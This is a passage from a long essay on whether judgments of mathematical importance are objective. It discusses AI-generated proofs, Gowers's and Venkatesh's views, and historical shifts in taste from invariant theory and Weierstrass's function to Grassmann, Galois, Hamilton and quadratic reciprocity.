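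Authors also have to argue that their work matters. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) describes papers and talks as places where authors justify the value of a problem as well as the steps of a proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proving, puts the whole burden of justifying a result on its producer. It challenges AI developers to send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society who can answer questions and persuade the audience that a result deserves their limited attention. It complains that the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 bypassed this scrutiny. Such a meeting would expose a speaker who didn't understand the proof, but it would also reward one who could make a minor result sound important.

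Hiring committees make some of the most consequential judgments. Johan Commelin led a project that used Lean to check a difficult theorem of the Fields Medalist Peter Scholze. Granville quotes a remark that it was unclear whether anyone could get an academic job for such work until Commelin found a permanent post at Utrecht. Granville himself thought the work made Commelin very employable. Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, noted that neither mathematicians nor computer scientists felt comfortable evaluating it.

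The slowest judgment comes when a result enters the textbooks. By then, Tao writes, mathematicians have restated it in its natural generality, replaced its first proof with the right one and connected it to neighbouring results. He considers this reworking the most valuable part of the process. In the past, solving a hard problem tended to produce new techniques, new students and eventually new textbooks, so mathematicians could treat solving problems as a proxy for their other goals. Tao expects this proxy to become unreliable if AI systems make proofs plentiful.

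Mathematicians would then have to decide what else they wanted, and it isn't clear that they agree. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) refers to "shared standards of depth, difficulty, and significance". Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, doubts there is a consensus on why mathematicians value the specific things they do. Both could be right, since people can agree about which theorems are important but disagree about why.

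Michael Harris, a number theorist who helped organise the 2022 symposium on Venkatesh's essay, thinks the usual way of discussing value is too narrow. In his notes from the symposium, he welcomed Venkatesh's attention to value because it lets people see mathematics as a way of life instead of a business that produces theorems for an imaginary market. Scientific American's *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?* reports that he regards mathematics as a free, creative activity pursued for its own sake, like art. If so, a consensus about what matters is partly a decision about how to live, which can be wise or foolish but isn't a measurement of anything. That consensus is also hard to identify, as Harris found. In Silicon Reckoner's *Replies to my fan mail*, he conceded to a critic that he'd had no right to speak for all mathematicians about what they find valuable.

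### Could status and fashion explain the agreement?

*Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) points out that in research mathematics, the people who solve major open problems get to judge the importance of everyone else's work. This could produce agreement even if nobody had any insight into importance.

Suppose two problems are equally promising, and a famous mathematician happens to choose the first. Students follow, because a popular subject offers more supervisors and jobs. Editors can easily find referees for papers on it. Some of the students win prizes and then sit on the committees that award prizes and jobs. Thirty years later, nearly everyone agrees that the first problem is more important. By then they may be right, because all that work will have connected it to the rest of mathematics while nobody was studying the second.

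Status can even affect how mathematicians treat a correct proof. Kummer needed ideal factors for numbers of the form a + b√−5, but in nine similar systems, the last of which uses √−163, factorisation is already unique. Gauss suspected that there are no others, and Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, published a proof of this in 1952. According to Venkatesh, mathematicians disregarded it until after Heegner's death, and recognised that it was essentially valid only once others had proved the same result. Readers had some reason for doubt, because Heegner relied on a textbook by Heinrich Weber that contained imprecise claims. But Heegner was also an outsider, and Venkatesh suspects that the proof was further hurt by its reliance on Weber's style, full of explicit formulas, which had gone out of fashion. Lean could have removed the doubts about correctness, but only if someone had been interested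 enough to write out the proof for it.

Fashion and status probably can't make an unproductive subject look productive for long, but they could easily determine which of several productive subjects people explore. Tao likes the mathematician Minhyong Kim's comparison of credibility to a currency, which mathematicians earn by proving theorems and spend on speculation. Someone who has earned it must at least be good at something that others can check. A popular problem that yields nothing will also eventually lose its followers.

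### Gowers's network

In the abstract of his 2022 Fields Institute symposium talk, *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, Timothy Gowers proposes that how interesting a statement is depends on objective features of how it fits into the corpus of mathematical knowledge, not just on taste. He adds that Venkatesh's essay makes the same point. In the abstract of another lecture, at the Collège de France, he extends the idea to machines. He thinks computers will have to make value judgments to prove interesting theorems, and that these judgments, like human ones, will reflect objective properties of the network of mathematical statements.

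We can picture this by drawing each statement as a point, with an arrow to each statement it helps to prove. Many arrows lead out from Euclid's theorem about primes, and hardly any from Hardy's fact about 8712 and 9801. Arrows can even lead out from an unproved statement such as the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have assumed in many papers to work out what would follow. Anyone can check where the arrows go, whatever they think of prime numbers. A machine that could identify the same arrows would have the same reasons to single out Euclid's theorem.

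However, the two abstracts describe different networks. The corpus of mathematical knowledge contains what people have actually proved, so fashion has helped to shape it. A statement's place in the corpus is an objective fact, but it might have been different if history had gone differently. The network of all possible statements doesn't depend on history, but it is much harder to interpret. Since the usual axioms already imply every theorem, an arrow from one statement to another has to mean that the first makes the second easier to prove. How easy a proof is depends on the available definitions, which someone has to choose.

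### Venkatesh on concepts and minds

In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh argues that mathematicians choose concepts partly to suit human minds. A good concept combines many ideas into one, so that people can hold a big argument in their limited memory, and it often draws on an intuition they already have.

Weber's textbook shows how the choice can depend on the tools available. Modern number theorists build the theory of certain highly symmetrical functions on a single function called j. Weber preferred a set of related functions, including one called f, although they were redundant and less elegant. He calculated by hand, and the values of f were much simpler. At √−11, for example, the value of f is a solution of

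x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2 = 0,

while the value of j is a solution of

x³ − 1122662608x² + 270413882112x − 653249011576832 = 0.

The difference hardly matters to someone with a computer, so Weber's reason for preferring f has mostly disappeared.

Venkatesh's best-known comparison involves AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. AlphaProof solved a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem that asks for all positive whole numbers a and b such that the largest number dividing both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. The only solution is a = b = 1, for which this divisor is always 2.

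AlphaProof worked modulo ab + 1, using only the remainders after division by ab + 1. For example, if a = 2 and b = 7, then ab + 1 = 15, and the remainders of the powers of 2 and of 7 repeat every four steps. When n is 3, 7, 11 and so on, 2ⁿ + 7 and 7ⁿ + 2 are both multiples of 15. For n = 3, they are 15 and 345. When n is 4, 8, 12 and so on, they leave remainders of 8 and 3, so their greatest common divisor never becomes constant. In general, ab + 1 divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a at regular intervals. If their greatest common divisor became constant, ab + 1 would have to divide both numbers at every later step, and therefore divide both a + 1 and b + 1. That can happen only if a and b are both 1.

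Venkatesh solved the problem by working modulo a prime p, as number theorists do instinctively. He asked when p divides both numbers and found that the difficulty arose when p divides ab + 1. Any odd prime led to a contradiction, so ab + 1 had to be a power of 2, a case he handled by working modulo 4. In the example above, he would have worked modulo 3 or modulo 5, whereas AlphaProof in effect handled both primes at once.

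Venkatesh prefers prime moduli because most of school algebra still works with them. Modulo 5, one can divide by any number except zero. Modulo 15, one can't divide by 3 or 5, and 3 × 5 is zero although neither factor is. He says this causes him "a certain amount of mental stress", and he admits that in his first attempt he divided modulo p − 1, which isn't prime, without noticing. AlphaProof may have had no such discomfort to avoid. Venkatesh doesn't know how it found its modulus, and he thinks it may be unhelpful to describe the process in terms of human thought.

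The example is suggestive but weak. Venkatesh says that a trained number theorist can switch between the approaches easily, though he finds enough psychological distance between them to be worth exploring. Human solutions to the problem also use ab + 1, and his own method led him to it too, which is what Gowers would expect if some features of a problem are there for any solver to find.

### Other minds and other histories

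If Gowers is right about the network of all possible statements, machines and mathematicians who had never met should come to value many of the same theorems. If interest depends on the existing body of mathematics, they might begin with different interests and converge as they learned each other's results. Under Venkatesh's argument, people with similar minds could develop similar concepts, but a different kind of mind could organise the same truths in a way people would struggle to follow. He thinks machines may change the language of mathematics so much that today's mathematicians and those of the near future could find each other almost unintelligible.

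Different purposes can have a similar effect even among people. A matrix is a grid of numbers that can represent a transformation such as a stretch, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches certain directions. Specialists in numerical calculation find eigenvalues with the QR algorithm, in which they write the matrix as a product of two simpler ones, Q × R, multiply these in the opposite order, and repeat. Pure mathematicians learn a theorem equivalent to the first step, but they didn't discover the algorithm, and few of those whom Venkatesh asked had heard of it. He blames the abstract language in which they learn the subject, where swapping Q and R makes little sense. The two groups had the same facts and the same kind of mind, but the pure mathematicians overlooked something that Venkatesh considers remarkable pure mathematics.

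There is also evidence of convergence. Mathematicians and physicists separately discovered that certain families of continuous symmetries come in pairs, and only later found that their discoveries were related. Venkatesh asks whether such coincidences reflect the unity of the world, the connections within mathematical culture or the limits of human minds. Gowers's argument depends on the first explanation, but examples from human history can't rule out the third, because they all come from human minds.

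Present AI systems can't settle the question either, because they have learned from human mathematics and may have absorbed its tastes. The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a test that would avoid this problem. As Gamburd (2026) describes it in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, a machine would start with no outside data or theory, as AlphaZero did when it taught itself chess, and would have to decide whether a famous conjecture of Ramanujan's is true. Sarnak expects it to fail, because he thinks such theorems depend on theories that mathematicians develop to understand and communicate ideas. Researchers could also look at which of its own results the machine kept using. Gowers's argument suggests that many of them would be familiar. On Venkatesh's view, people might recognise the theorems but not the concepts behind them. If mathematicians agreed on what matters only because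 of status and fashion, there would be no reason to expect any overlap, since the machine would have had no famous mathematicians to follow.

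## What do changes in mathematical taste show?

Fashion and insight can both produce agreement within a generation, but they should look different over a century. If mathematicians only follow one another, their taste could change without anyone having learned anything, whereas if they are detecting something, it should change mostly in response to discoveries. The history of mathematics contains examples of both kinds of change.

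### The decline of invariant theory

The discriminant of x² + 5xy + 6y², the quantity b² − 4ac from the quadratic formula, is 25 − 24 = 1. Replacing x with x + y gives x² + 7xy + 12y², whose discriminant is also 1 (49 − 48). Mathematicians call the discriminant an invariant because a whole family of substitutions leaves it unchanged. Parshall (2024), in *A Convergence of Paths*, traces the theory of invariants to the early 1850s, when Arthur Cayley, Sylvester and Charles Hermite came to it by different routes. Rota (2001), in *What is invariant theory, really?*, thought that an international community of scientists had seldom felt so united by one ideal for so long.

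Much of the work was long calculation by hand. The main question was whether a finite list of invariants can always produce all the others by addition and multiplication. For quadratic expressions in x and y, the discriminant alone is enough, and fourth-degree expressions need two invariants. Paul Gordan, the leading specialist, proved in 1868 that a finite list exists for any degree in two variables, and his proof showed how to calculate it.

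Hilbert settled the question for any number of variables in 1888, with hardly any calculation. *mathematics versus theology* (Felscher, 1999) sets out the main step as Hilbert published it in 1890. Hilbert took an infinite collection of expressions and supposed that no finite selection from it could produce the rest. He could then choose one expression, a second that the first could not produce, a third that the first two could not produce, and so on for ever. But no such endless sequence is possible, so some finite selection must be enough, though the argument doesn't show which one.

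Gordan is supposed to have responded, "This is not mathematics, it is theology." Writers often repeat the remark as an old guard's protest, but the evidence for it is poor. Felscher calls it hearsay because it doesn't seem to appear in Gordan's writings. The philosopher Colin McLarty could find no source earlier than a 1914 obituary of Gordan, about 25 years after the event, though he believed in 1999 that Gordan had said it. *Algebra 1 versus Algebra 2* (Corfield, 2007) summarises McLarty's research. One contemporary took the remark as a compliment. Hilbert credited Gordan with "stimulating help", and Gordan supported the new proof, although he wanted a clearer argument before a journal printed it. He had some reason for this, since according to Olszewski the proof in Hilbert's first short announcements was incorrect. Gordan later simplified Hilbert's argument himself. His doctoral student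 Emmy Noether became a founder of modern abstract algebra. In *Emmy Noether's first great mathematics and the culmination of first-phase logicism*, McLarty (2011) argues that she combined Gordan's style with Hilbert's instead of abandoning it.

Still, by the early twentieth century many mathematicians regarded invariant theory as dead. The usual explanation is that Hilbert had solved its main problem. Fisher (1967), in *The Last Invariant Theorists*, looked instead at the specialists' careers, because a subject also needs an audience and a new generation of specialists. He noted that logicians carried on with other questions after Gödel showed that Hilbert's main goal in logic was unattainable. So a field can survive the loss of its central problem. A reviewer of Fisher's earlier article, *The death of a mathematical theory*, thought that the specialists' symbolic method of calculation would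 have died anyway because it had too few uses.

The subject later revived. Kung and Rota (1984) described it as back at the forefront of mathematics, with modern algebra and combinatorics supplying tools that the Victorians had lacked. Kung and Rota worked on the subject themselves, so they were advocates as well as historians.

### Functions without slopes

A function is continuous if its graph has no breaks, and differentiable at a point if its graph has a definite slope there. Many early nineteenth-century mathematicians believed that a continuous function must be differentiable except at isolated points, and some textbooks claimed to prove it.

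In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a continuous function with no slope anywhere. It is a sum of infinitely many waves. In one version, each wave is half as tall as the one before but 13 times as frequent, so it is 6.5 times as steep. The heights shrink fast enough for the sum to have no breaks. But zooming in always reveals finer and steeper waves, so the graph never starts to look straight.

Venkatesh lists such functions among the discoveries that made mathematicians fear something was wrong with their subject. Hermite, one of the most respected mathematicians in France, wrote to Thomas Stieltjes in 1893 that he turned away from them in "fright and horror". Poincaré called them monsters in *Science and Method*. He complained that people invented them only to show that earlier mathematicians had reasoned badly, and predicted that nobody would ever get anything more out of them.

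He was wrong. In the 1920s Norbert Wiener built a mathematical model of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. In 1933 he, Raymond Paley and Antoni Zygmund proved that, with probability 1, a path in this model has no slope at any moment. Stefan Banach had shown two years earlier that, in a precise sense, nearly all continuous functions have no slope at any point, so the functions that Hermite preferred are the exceptions. Students now meet Weierstrass's function in ordinary analysis courses, and economists use Wiener's paths to model share prices.

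### Triangles and axioms

A median of a triangle joins a corner to the middle of the opposite side. In 1873 Émile Lemoine reflected each median across the line that bisects the angle at its corner, and showed that the three reflected lines meet at a point. This point's distances from the sides are proportional to the sides' lengths. In a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, the distances are 0.72, 0.96 and 1.2.

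Over the next few decades, mathematicians, teachers and amateurs found many special points, lines and circles of this kind. University mathematicians then largely lost interest. Philip Davis, who told this history in a 1995 article, *The Rise, Fall, and Possible Transfiguration of Triangle Geometry*, hoped that computers would transform the subject, because they can draw and measure thousands of triangles and find coincidences that nobody has noticed. A catalogue that Clark Kimberling began in the 1990s now lists tens of thousands of special points, but triangle geometry has not regained its former standing in universities. Nobody had shown its theorems to be false. The most likely reason for the decline is that they seldom helped anyone working on something else. Hardy made the same objection to the fact about 8712 and 9801.

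Postulational analysis was the study of different sets of axioms for the same structure. According to Venkatesh, Hilbert's 1899 book on the axioms of geometry prompted a wave of this work in the United States. In 1902 Huntington defined a group with three axioms, and soon afterwards with four. E. H. Moore preferred five, and in 1905 Leonard Dickson offered a different set of four. Each of them checked that no axiom followed from the others.

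One does this by finding something that satisfies every axiom except the one in question. For example, subtraction of whole numbers, including negative ones, has an element that changes nothing when subtracted (a − 0 = a), and every number has a partner that takes it to zero (a − a = 0). But (5 − 3) − 1 is 1, while 5 − (3 − 1) is 3, so the rule that brackets don't matter cannot follow from the other two properties.

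Well-known mathematicians such as Oswald Veblen, and later Wiener, took part, but the field had faded by about 1930. It returned with electronic computers. In 1965 John Robinson pointed out that each step in a proof had always needed to be simple enough for a person to grasp at once, and that a machine does not need this limit. McCune's single equation for groups came out of a project that used Robinson's methods. Its proof is about thirty lines long, and each step is far too complicated for a reader to grasp at once.

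### The rise of combinatorics

Kung (2024) writes in *Gian-Carlo Rota* that when Rota was a student at Princeton in the early 1950s, people there ranked mathematics by how close it came to "Germanic number theory". Combinatorics ranked low. In a passage that readers of Corfield's post discussed, Rota recalled that lattice theory, a neighbouring subject about ordered structures, met with "visceral and widespread hatred" from about 1940 to 1979. He thought personality clashes couldn't explain hostility to an entire field. He suggested that algebraists were pursuing two subjects, one aimed at number theory and algebraic geometry and the other at combinatorics. One of the readers doubted that anyone could draw the line so sharply.

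Gowers defended combinatorics in his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000). He distinguished mathematicians who solve problems to understand mathematics better from those who want to understand mathematics to solve problems better. The first group, the theory-builders, had more prestige and tended to see combinatorics as a collection of unrelated puzzles. Gowers replied that combinatorics does have general ideas, but that they are hard to state as theorems.

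One of his examples is an argument that Erdős published in 1947. It shows that 1,024 people can attend a conference without any 20 of them all knowing one another or all being strangers. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. A particular group of 20 contains 190 pairs, so the chance that they are all acquainted or all strangers is 1 in 2¹⁸⁹. There are fewer than 2¹³⁹ possible groups of 20. The expected number that are all acquainted or all strangers is therefore less than 1 in 2⁵⁰, so some outcome of the tosses must contain none. Like Hilbert, Erdős proved that something exists without producing it. The result about conferences has little direct use, but mathematicians and computer scientists have since solved problems throughout their fields by choosing at random.

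The standing of combinatorics has risen a great deal. Szemerédi won the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2012, and László Lovász and Avi Wigderson shared it in 2021. Computer scientists needed results about networks and algorithms, and number theorists such as Green and Tao found that they could answer their own questions with combinatorial methods.

### McAllister's aesthetic induction

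The philosopher James McAllister proposed a mechanism for such changes, which he called the aesthetic induction, in his book *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996). In his account, scientists notice which features their successful theories have had, such as symmetry or a mechanical model, and gradually come to find those features beautiful. The more success theories with a given feature have had, the more weight scientists give that feature when they judge beauty. A theory with unfamiliar features therefore looks ugly until it has built up a record of success. McAllister later applied the idea to mathematical proofs.

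The reception of Weierstrass's function fits McAllister's account well. By Hermite's time, smooth functions had described planets, waves and heat for two centuries, so the account predicts that he would find a function without slopes repellent. It also predicts that opinion would soften only after such functions had proved useful, as happened. But it further predicts that people came to find these functions beautiful, and they may only have stopped minding them. Familiarity would also explain the change, since every student of analysis now meets these functions, whether or not they are useful. To separate the two explanations, we would need a feature that mathematicians met constantly but that brought them little success.

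Invariant theory is a harder test of McAllister's reasoning. Hilbert's abstract style became more attractive after it succeeded, and it spread through the rest of algebra. But explicit calculation had also succeeded for decades, producing results such as Gordan's theorem, so by that reasoning it should have kept much of its appeal.

McAllister could answer that Hilbert's success was more important than all the earlier ones, but it is unclear what counts as success in mathematics. In physics, a theory succeeds if it predicts what people observe, whether or not anyone finds it beautiful. If a mathematical style succeeds by producing correct theorems, triangle geometry succeeded and should have stayed in fashion. If only important theorems count, the aesthetic induction presupposes the judgments of significance whose history it is supposed to explain.

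### Drift, convergence and correction

A change of taste can follow at least three patterns, which have different implications for objectivity. One is drift, in which later mathematicians prefer something else but know nothing that shows the earlier preference was mistaken. Signs of drift are that both sides accept the same theorems, the preference later swings back, or it depends on where people trained. The language of algebra has changed in this way several times. Venkatesh quotes André Weil, who compared his contemporaries' private languages to Babel in the introduction to his book on the foundations of algebraic geometry, written in 1944. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, has since written that nobody should ever have to read that book again.

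Convergence occurs when people who begin with different values come to admire the same things. Their agreement is evidence that they have found something only if it does not come from imitation or from one side dying out. The strongest evidence would be agreement between two communities that had no contact, or that disagreed about what mathematics is for.

A change in mathematical taste is a correction only if the old judgment rested on a belief that a new mathematical discovery shows to be false, so that people who held the judgment have a reason to give it up by their own standards. If some of them do give it up, and the change comes soon after the discovery, that is good evidence of correction.

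Functions without slopes are the clearest case of correction. Poincaré had said what he expected of these functions, and Wiener's work showed that he was wrong, but it came too late for Poincaré or Hermite to respond.

Hilbert's theorem was also a correction, because it showed that mathematicians could answer the main question about invariants without calculating them. Gordan accepted this. But the theorem was no reason to stop wanting lists of invariants, which still had to be calculated. The wider loss of interest in explicit methods therefore looks more like drift in taste. Interest has partly returned now that computers can do the calculations.

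Triangle geometry is probably a case of drift, though one could argue that mathematicians learned from experience that it led to little further mathematics. Postulational analysis doesn't fit any of the patterns neatly. People may have valued its results no more in 1980 than in 1930, but the results had become much easier to obtain.

Combinatorics is the best candidate for convergence in mathematical taste, because computer scientists and number theorists came to value it for different reasons. But the two groups were not isolated from each other, and taste changed partly because a mistaken belief was corrected. Anyone who had dismissed combinatorics because they thought it had nothing to offer number theory had to reconsider after Green and Tao proved their theorem about primes.

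### Does change make taste subjective?

Anti-objectivists can argue that if importance were a fact, experts who studied it for long enough should agree on what is important. But each generation finds some of its predecessors' favourite subjects dull, and today's favourites will presumably seem dull to later generations. Fisher adds that an outsider who calls a dead theory unimportant or too computational is only taking sides in the original dispute. He thinks such a dispute ends only when one of the groups disappears.

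The sociologist David Bloor made a bolder claim in *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus*. He started from Imre Lakatos's history of Euler's formula, which states that the corners and faces of a solid together outnumber its edges by two. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has 16 corners, 12 faces and 24 edges, so its corners and faces outnumber its edges by four. Some mathematicians refused to count such shapes as proper solids, while others restricted the theorem or looked for a better one. Bloor thought it should be possible to predict the social circumstances behind each response. If society affects even how mathematicians treat a counterexample, it presumably affects their taste more.

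But mathematicians can also make such a dispute unnecessary by understanding the example better. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, one outside and one inside, and each contributes two to the difference. Mathematicians who understand this can explain why the formula usually works and why it failed here, whether or not they count the hollow cube as a polyhedron.

Objectivists also reply that beliefs about physics have changed without making physics subjective. Many eighteenth-century scientists thought that heat was a fluid, and they were wrong. Ideas about proof have changed as well. Ochigame (2023), in *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor*, argues that mathematicians have never agreed on a single criterion for verifying a proof, and mentions a seventeenth-century controversy over whether geometers should reject proofs by contradiction. If change were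 enough to make a judgment subjective, judgments about whether a proof is correct would be subjective too.

This reply defeats the simplest version of the argument, but it shows only that importance could be objective despite the changes. Physicists also had evidence that didn't depend on their preferences. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the drill kept turning, which is hard to explain if heat is a fluid stored in the metal. No experiment or theorem gave similar evidence against the importance of triangle geometry. Its enthusiasts could have agreed with the mathematicians who left the subject about the content of its theorems and how rarely other people used them, and still have thought the theorems worth finding.

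The comparison with physics therefore works for corrections but not for drift, and even a correction may leave part of the old judgment standing. Wiener refuted Poincaré's forecast that these functions would never be of any further use. Hermite's horror at them involved no forecast, so he could have learned all about Brownian motion and still wished that its paths were smoother.

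## Can later results show that a judgment of value was right?

Later discoveries can support a judgment of value as well as refute one. Poincaré wrongly predicted that functions without slopes would lead to nothing more, but some mathematicians who insisted that a neglected idea would matter were right. In these cases of delayed vindication, someone judges a concept or conjecture valuable while others doubt or ignore it. Mathematicians later develop the idea and use it to solve problems posed for other reasons. This last condition matters because the followers of almost any theory can invent questions for it to answer.

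*History of mathematics illuminates philosophy of mathematics* (2024) also treats judgments of fruitfulness as forecasts. It distinguishes a method, which works in many cases, from a trick, which works only in the case at hand. When an idea is new, it can be hard to tell which it is.

### Grassmann's theory of extension

Hermann Grassmann was a schoolteacher in the Prussian city of Stettin who seems to have had no university training in mathematics. In 1844 he published a book on his theory of extension. He explained in the foreword that geometry is limited to the space we find in nature, and that he wanted an abstract branch of mathematics with similar laws but no such limit.

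One of his main ideas was a way to multiply directions. Let e₁ be one step east and e₂ one step north. In Grassmann's outer product, a direction times itself is zero, and swapping two directions changes the sign, so e₂e₁ = −e₁e₂. Multiplying two arrows then gives, for example,

(3e₁ + e₂)(e₁ + 4e₂) = 12e₁e₂ + e₂e₁ = 11e₁e₂.

The parallelogram with these arrows as its sides has an area of 11. Three arrows in space multiply to give a volume in the same way, and the product is zero if all three lie in one plane. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the rules, so they work just as well in ten dimensions as in two.

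Hardly anyone read the book. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Hermann Gunther Grassmann* (2008), the geometer August Möbius disliked its many new concepts and its philosophical language, and declined to review it. But he encouraged Grassmann to enter a competition based on a problem Gottfried Leibniz had posed in 1679, which was to find an algebra that worked directly with points, lines and planes instead of coordinates. Grassmann won in 1846, but his was the only entry, according to MacTutor's *Hermann Günter Grassmann*. When he applied for a university post the next year, the Prussian ministry of education asked Kummer for an opinion. Kummer found "commendably good material expressed in a deficient form", and Grassmann remained a schoolteacher.

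Grassmann rewrote the whole book in 1862. In the new foreword, he predicted that even if the work lay unused for another seventeen years or longer, its ideas would one day return, "perhaps in a new form". Mathematicians ignored this version too, and he turned to Sanskrit, which brought him much more recognition.

A few mathematicians took up Grassmann's ideas around the time of his death in 1877, and Élie Cartan later used them in his work on differential forms, which measure tiny lengths, areas and volumes at each point of a space. With differential forms, a single equation covers several theorems that people had proved separately while studying gravity, electricity and fluids. The outer product also describes electrons. Swapping two electrons reverses the sign of the expression that physicists use for the pair, and no two electrons can be in the same state, just as a direction times itself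 is zero. Physicists who had no interest in proving Grassmann right discovered these facts by studying atoms.

This is strong evidence that Grassmann's ideas were valuable, but weaker evidence that his judgment was better than his contemporaries'. Kummer had called the material good and objected to how Grassmann presented it. Möbius thought enough of the theory to write an essay explaining it, which appeared with the prize entry.

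### Galois's groups

On 29 May 1832, the day before the duel that killed him at 20, Évariste Galois summarised his discoveries in a letter to his friend Auguste Chevalier. In a passage that Sugimoto and Tajima reproduce, he asked Chevalier to seek a public opinion from Gauss or Carl Jacobi, another leading mathematician, on the importance of his theorems rather than their truth.

The Academy of Sciences in Paris had rejected Galois's main paper the year before. Siméon Denis Poisson, who reported on it, found the argument too unclear to check. He also doubted that the result was what Galois had promised, because he expected a test of an equation's coefficients and Galois's condition referred to its unknown solutions.

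The paper was about which equations have solutions that can be written using only arithmetic and roots. The quadratic formula gives such solutions for equations of degree two, and similar formulas exist for degrees three and four, but Niels Abel had proved in the 1820s that no such formula covers every equation of degree five. Galois wanted to know which particular equations can be solved in this way.

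He answered this by studying how the solutions can change places. The equation (x² − 2)(x² − 3) = 0 has the solutions √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. If we swap √2 with −√2, every true statement about the solutions that uses only arithmetic and ordinary fractions stays true. Swapping √2 with √3 makes some of these statements false, since "the square of √2 is 2" becomes "the square of √3 is 2". Of the 24 ways to rearrange the four solutions, only four keep all such statements true, and these four form the group of the equation.

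Galois showed that the solutions can be written with roots exactly when the group can be taken apart in a suitable series of stages, each corresponding to taking a root. Here there are two, one for √2 and one for √3. For x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, all 120 rearrangements of the five solutions pass the test. The first stage reduces the 120 to 60, but those 60 can't be taken apart any further. So the equation's solution near 1.167 can't be written exactly using only arithmetic and roots.

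Joseph Liouville published Galois's paper in 1846. In 1870 Camille Jordan published a 667-page treatise on groups, which he described as only a commentary on Galois. By then mathematicians had started to use groups for other purposes. In 1891 Evgraf Fedorov and Arthur Schoenflies independently used groups of movements to list the 230 possible symmetry types of a crystal, a problem unrelated to solving equations. Galois had also invented number systems with finitely many members, in which one can still divide by anything except zero. Engineers now use one with 256 members to make QR codes readable when part of the pattern is missing.

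The later uses are better evidence for the value of Galois's concepts than for the value of the theorem he hoped Gauss would admire. Few people now need to know whether an equation can be solved by radicals, and Poisson was right that Galois's condition for this is awkward to apply. But groups became valuable for reasons that neither Galois nor Poisson could have foreseen.

### Hamilton's quaternions

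William Rowan Hamilton, an Irish mathematician, was at least as confident as Grassmann and much better known. Complex numbers describe points in a plane, and he wanted numbers that would do the same for space. In 1843 he found the quaternions, which use three different square roots of −1:

i² = j² = k² = ijk = −1

It follows that ij = k but ji = −k, so the order of multiplication matters. Hamilton compared the importance of this discovery for his century with that of calculus for the seventeenth. He worked on quaternions for the last 22 years of his life.

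Unlike Grassmann, Hamilton found readers. Cesare Burali-Forti, an Italian mathematician, wrote that Hamilton's contemporaries soon knew and appreciated quaternions and even applied them, whereas he thought Grassmann's system was more powerful but too abstractly presented. Quaternions nevertheless lost their place as the standard language of physics. The arrows from the earlier example show one reason. As quaternions, they give

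(3i + j)(i + 4j) = −7 + 11k.

The 11 is again the area of the parallelogram. The 7 measures how far the arrows point the same way, which physicists need to calculate the work done by a force. Hamilton's product always gives both numbers, but physicists usually want only one. In the late nineteenth century the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs and the English engineer Oliver Heaviside defined the two as separate products, now called the dot product and the cross product. Gibbs preferred Grassmann's ideas to quaternions because they were less limited. Grassmann's product extends to ten dimensions, unlike Hamilton's.

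Much of Hamilton's work on quaternions survived. Students still learn both halves of his product, and programmers use quaternions to rotate objects in computer games and to steer spacecraft. In 1878 William Clifford combined them with Grassmann's algebra, and physicists use the resulting systems in relativistic quantum mechanics. If Hamilton had claimed only that quaternions would be useful, we would count him among the successes. But he ranked them with calculus, and no one today would do that.

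### A notation that looked arbitrary

In *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, Tappenden considers whether a concept's fruitfulness shows that it was a good concept all along, or only that people found something to do with it. The example is quadratic reciprocity, a theorem that Gauss proved repeatedly.

A number is a square modulo p if it leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by p. Quanta Magazine gives 7 and 11 as an example. Dividing 11 by 7 leaves 4, which is a square, so 11 is a square modulo 7. But no square leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11, so 7 is not a square modulo 11. The numbers 5 and 11 are each a square modulo the other.

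For any two different odd primes, we can ask whether each one differs from a square number by a multiple of the other. Quadratic reciprocity states that the two answers are opposite if both primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and are otherwise the same. Division by 7 seems unrelated to division by 11, so even after seeing several proofs, mathematicians have wanted to know why the law holds.

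Adrien-Marie Legendre introduced a symbol for such questions in 1798, according to CTNT's *Background on Quadratic Reciprocity* (2024). The Legendre symbol (a/p) is 1 if a is a square modulo p, −1 if it is not, and 0 if p divides a. The law then fits on one line:

(p/q) × (q/p) = (−1)^((p − 1)(q − 1)/4)

For 7 and 11 the exponent is 15, so the product is −1 and the answers differ. For 5 and 11 the exponent is 10, so the product is 1 and the answers agree.

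*Quadratic Reciprocity* (2007), a blog post, calls the symbol a "gadget" and a "trick". The symbol may make the law look simple only by moving the separate cases into a definition. Tappenden remarks that inventing a word for anything that is either a milkshake or Saturn does not produce a unified theory of the two.

He answers that mathematicians can investigate the symbol itself. They have found, for example, that the symbol of a product is the product of the symbols. Neither 3 nor 5 is a square modulo 7, so each gets −1. Their product, 15, should therefore get 1, and it does, because it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, and 1 is a square. Berger (2024), in *Three proofs of quadratic reciprocity and their impact on twentieth century mathematics*, derives this property from a formula of Leonhard Euler's that needs no separate cases. The formula says that (a/p) is the remainder when a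 is raised to the power (p − 1)/2 and divided by p, with a remainder of p − 1 counted as −1. For 2 modulo 7 this gives 2³ = 8, which leaves remainder 1, so 2 is a square. For 3 it gives 3³ = 27, which is one less than a multiple of 7, so 3 is not a square.

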